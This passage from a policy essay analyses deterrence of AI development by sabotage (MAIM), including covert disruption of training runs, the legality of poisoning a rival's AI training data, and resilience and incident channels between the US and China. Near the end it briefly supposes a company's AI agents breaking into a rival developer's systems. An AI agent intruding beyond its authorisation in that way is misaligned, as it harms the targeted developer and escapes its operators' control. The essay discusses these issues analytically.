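Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states would dare carry out the threat. They note that in 2018 the US government declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If the US government expected them to back down, the threat wouldn't deter the US.

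Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as a proportionate response to a state that is trying to gain total power. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The most important weakness in this comparison is that Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in 2025, whereas the United States and China can destroy each other's cities. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres took place during a war, so they don't show that a state would risk such a strike in peacetime.

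Secret sabotage carries less risk of war, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend preparing more ways to do it so that states can avoid physical attacks. They observe that training runs are already unpredictable, so the victim may not realise it has been attacked. But secret sabotage can delay a project without deterring the people who run it, because a government that mistakes an attack for a broken machine receives no warning and will repair the machine and carry on.

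A government could also mistake ordinary failures for sabotage. Large training runs break down every few hours for ordinary reasons, and a government that had heard public threats of sabotage might take an unusually high number of failures for an attack. If it retaliated, it would start the conflict that the escalation ladder was meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage, but equally high if the United States races to control AI by itself.

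### What international law allows

International law may be more permissive towards quiet sabotage than towards open threats. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force except with consent, with authorisation by the Security Council, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to count as force. Stuxnet is a harder case because it broke machines. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, though no state has officially said so.

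A second rule forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Whether data poisoning breaks this rule depends mainly on its purpose. It might if the United States meant to dictate China's actions. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, though they stress that they aren't recommending it. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese operation against an American developer, so American companies can't expect much protection from international law.

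MAIM is hard to reconcile with this law. Its purpose is to make a rival give up a project, which seems much more like coercion than quietly slowing it down. Deterrence requires a government to explain its demands clearly, but doing so strengthens the legal case against it. Publishing an escalation ladder that includes missile strikes might also count as a threat of force.

Self-defence might excuse sabotage if building superintelligence were an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that trying to gain dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack. They considered AI in general, so their conclusion might not hold for a system about to give one state control over all the others. But the state that struck first would have to show that the danger was imminent,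 and by Arnold's argument it might not know whether it was.

### Resilience, declared policy and an incident channel

Some RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less useful than threaten more of it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) centres on making the AI industry more resilient, and draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance.

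Resilience lowers the gain from an attack as well as its chance of success. If a developer can restart its run at another site within a week, an attacker who destroys the first site delays the run by a week at most. This works against both companies and states, and the victim doesn't have to identify the attacker. The spare chips and sites are expensive, though, and a rival that believed in MAIM might see them as preparation for a bid for dominance.

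Punishment requires a clearer threat, because it can't deter attackers who don't know about it. In the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked a national deterrence strategy first for importance. The strategy would consist of clear government policies that showed a credible commitment to defending AI developers. It didn't reach the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for how hard a project is and how much others are already doing.

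A government could easily declare that it would retaliate against sabotage, but making others believe it would be harder. It would need to be able to identify an attacker and be willing to accept the consequences of retaliating. It would also have to decide which attacks deserved a response. If it promised to punish every intrusion, rivals would soon discover that it didn't mean it, but if it punished only the destruction of data centres, they might conclude that corrupting a training run was safe.

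A declared policy would also be more dangerous if governments couldn't tell an attack from an accident. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If agents from a Chinese company broke into an American developer, Washington could use such a channel to ask whether anyone had ordered it, and Beijing could help shut the agents down. Quick help would be some evidence of an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could offer help only by stopping its own operation or risking exposure when the agents kept going.
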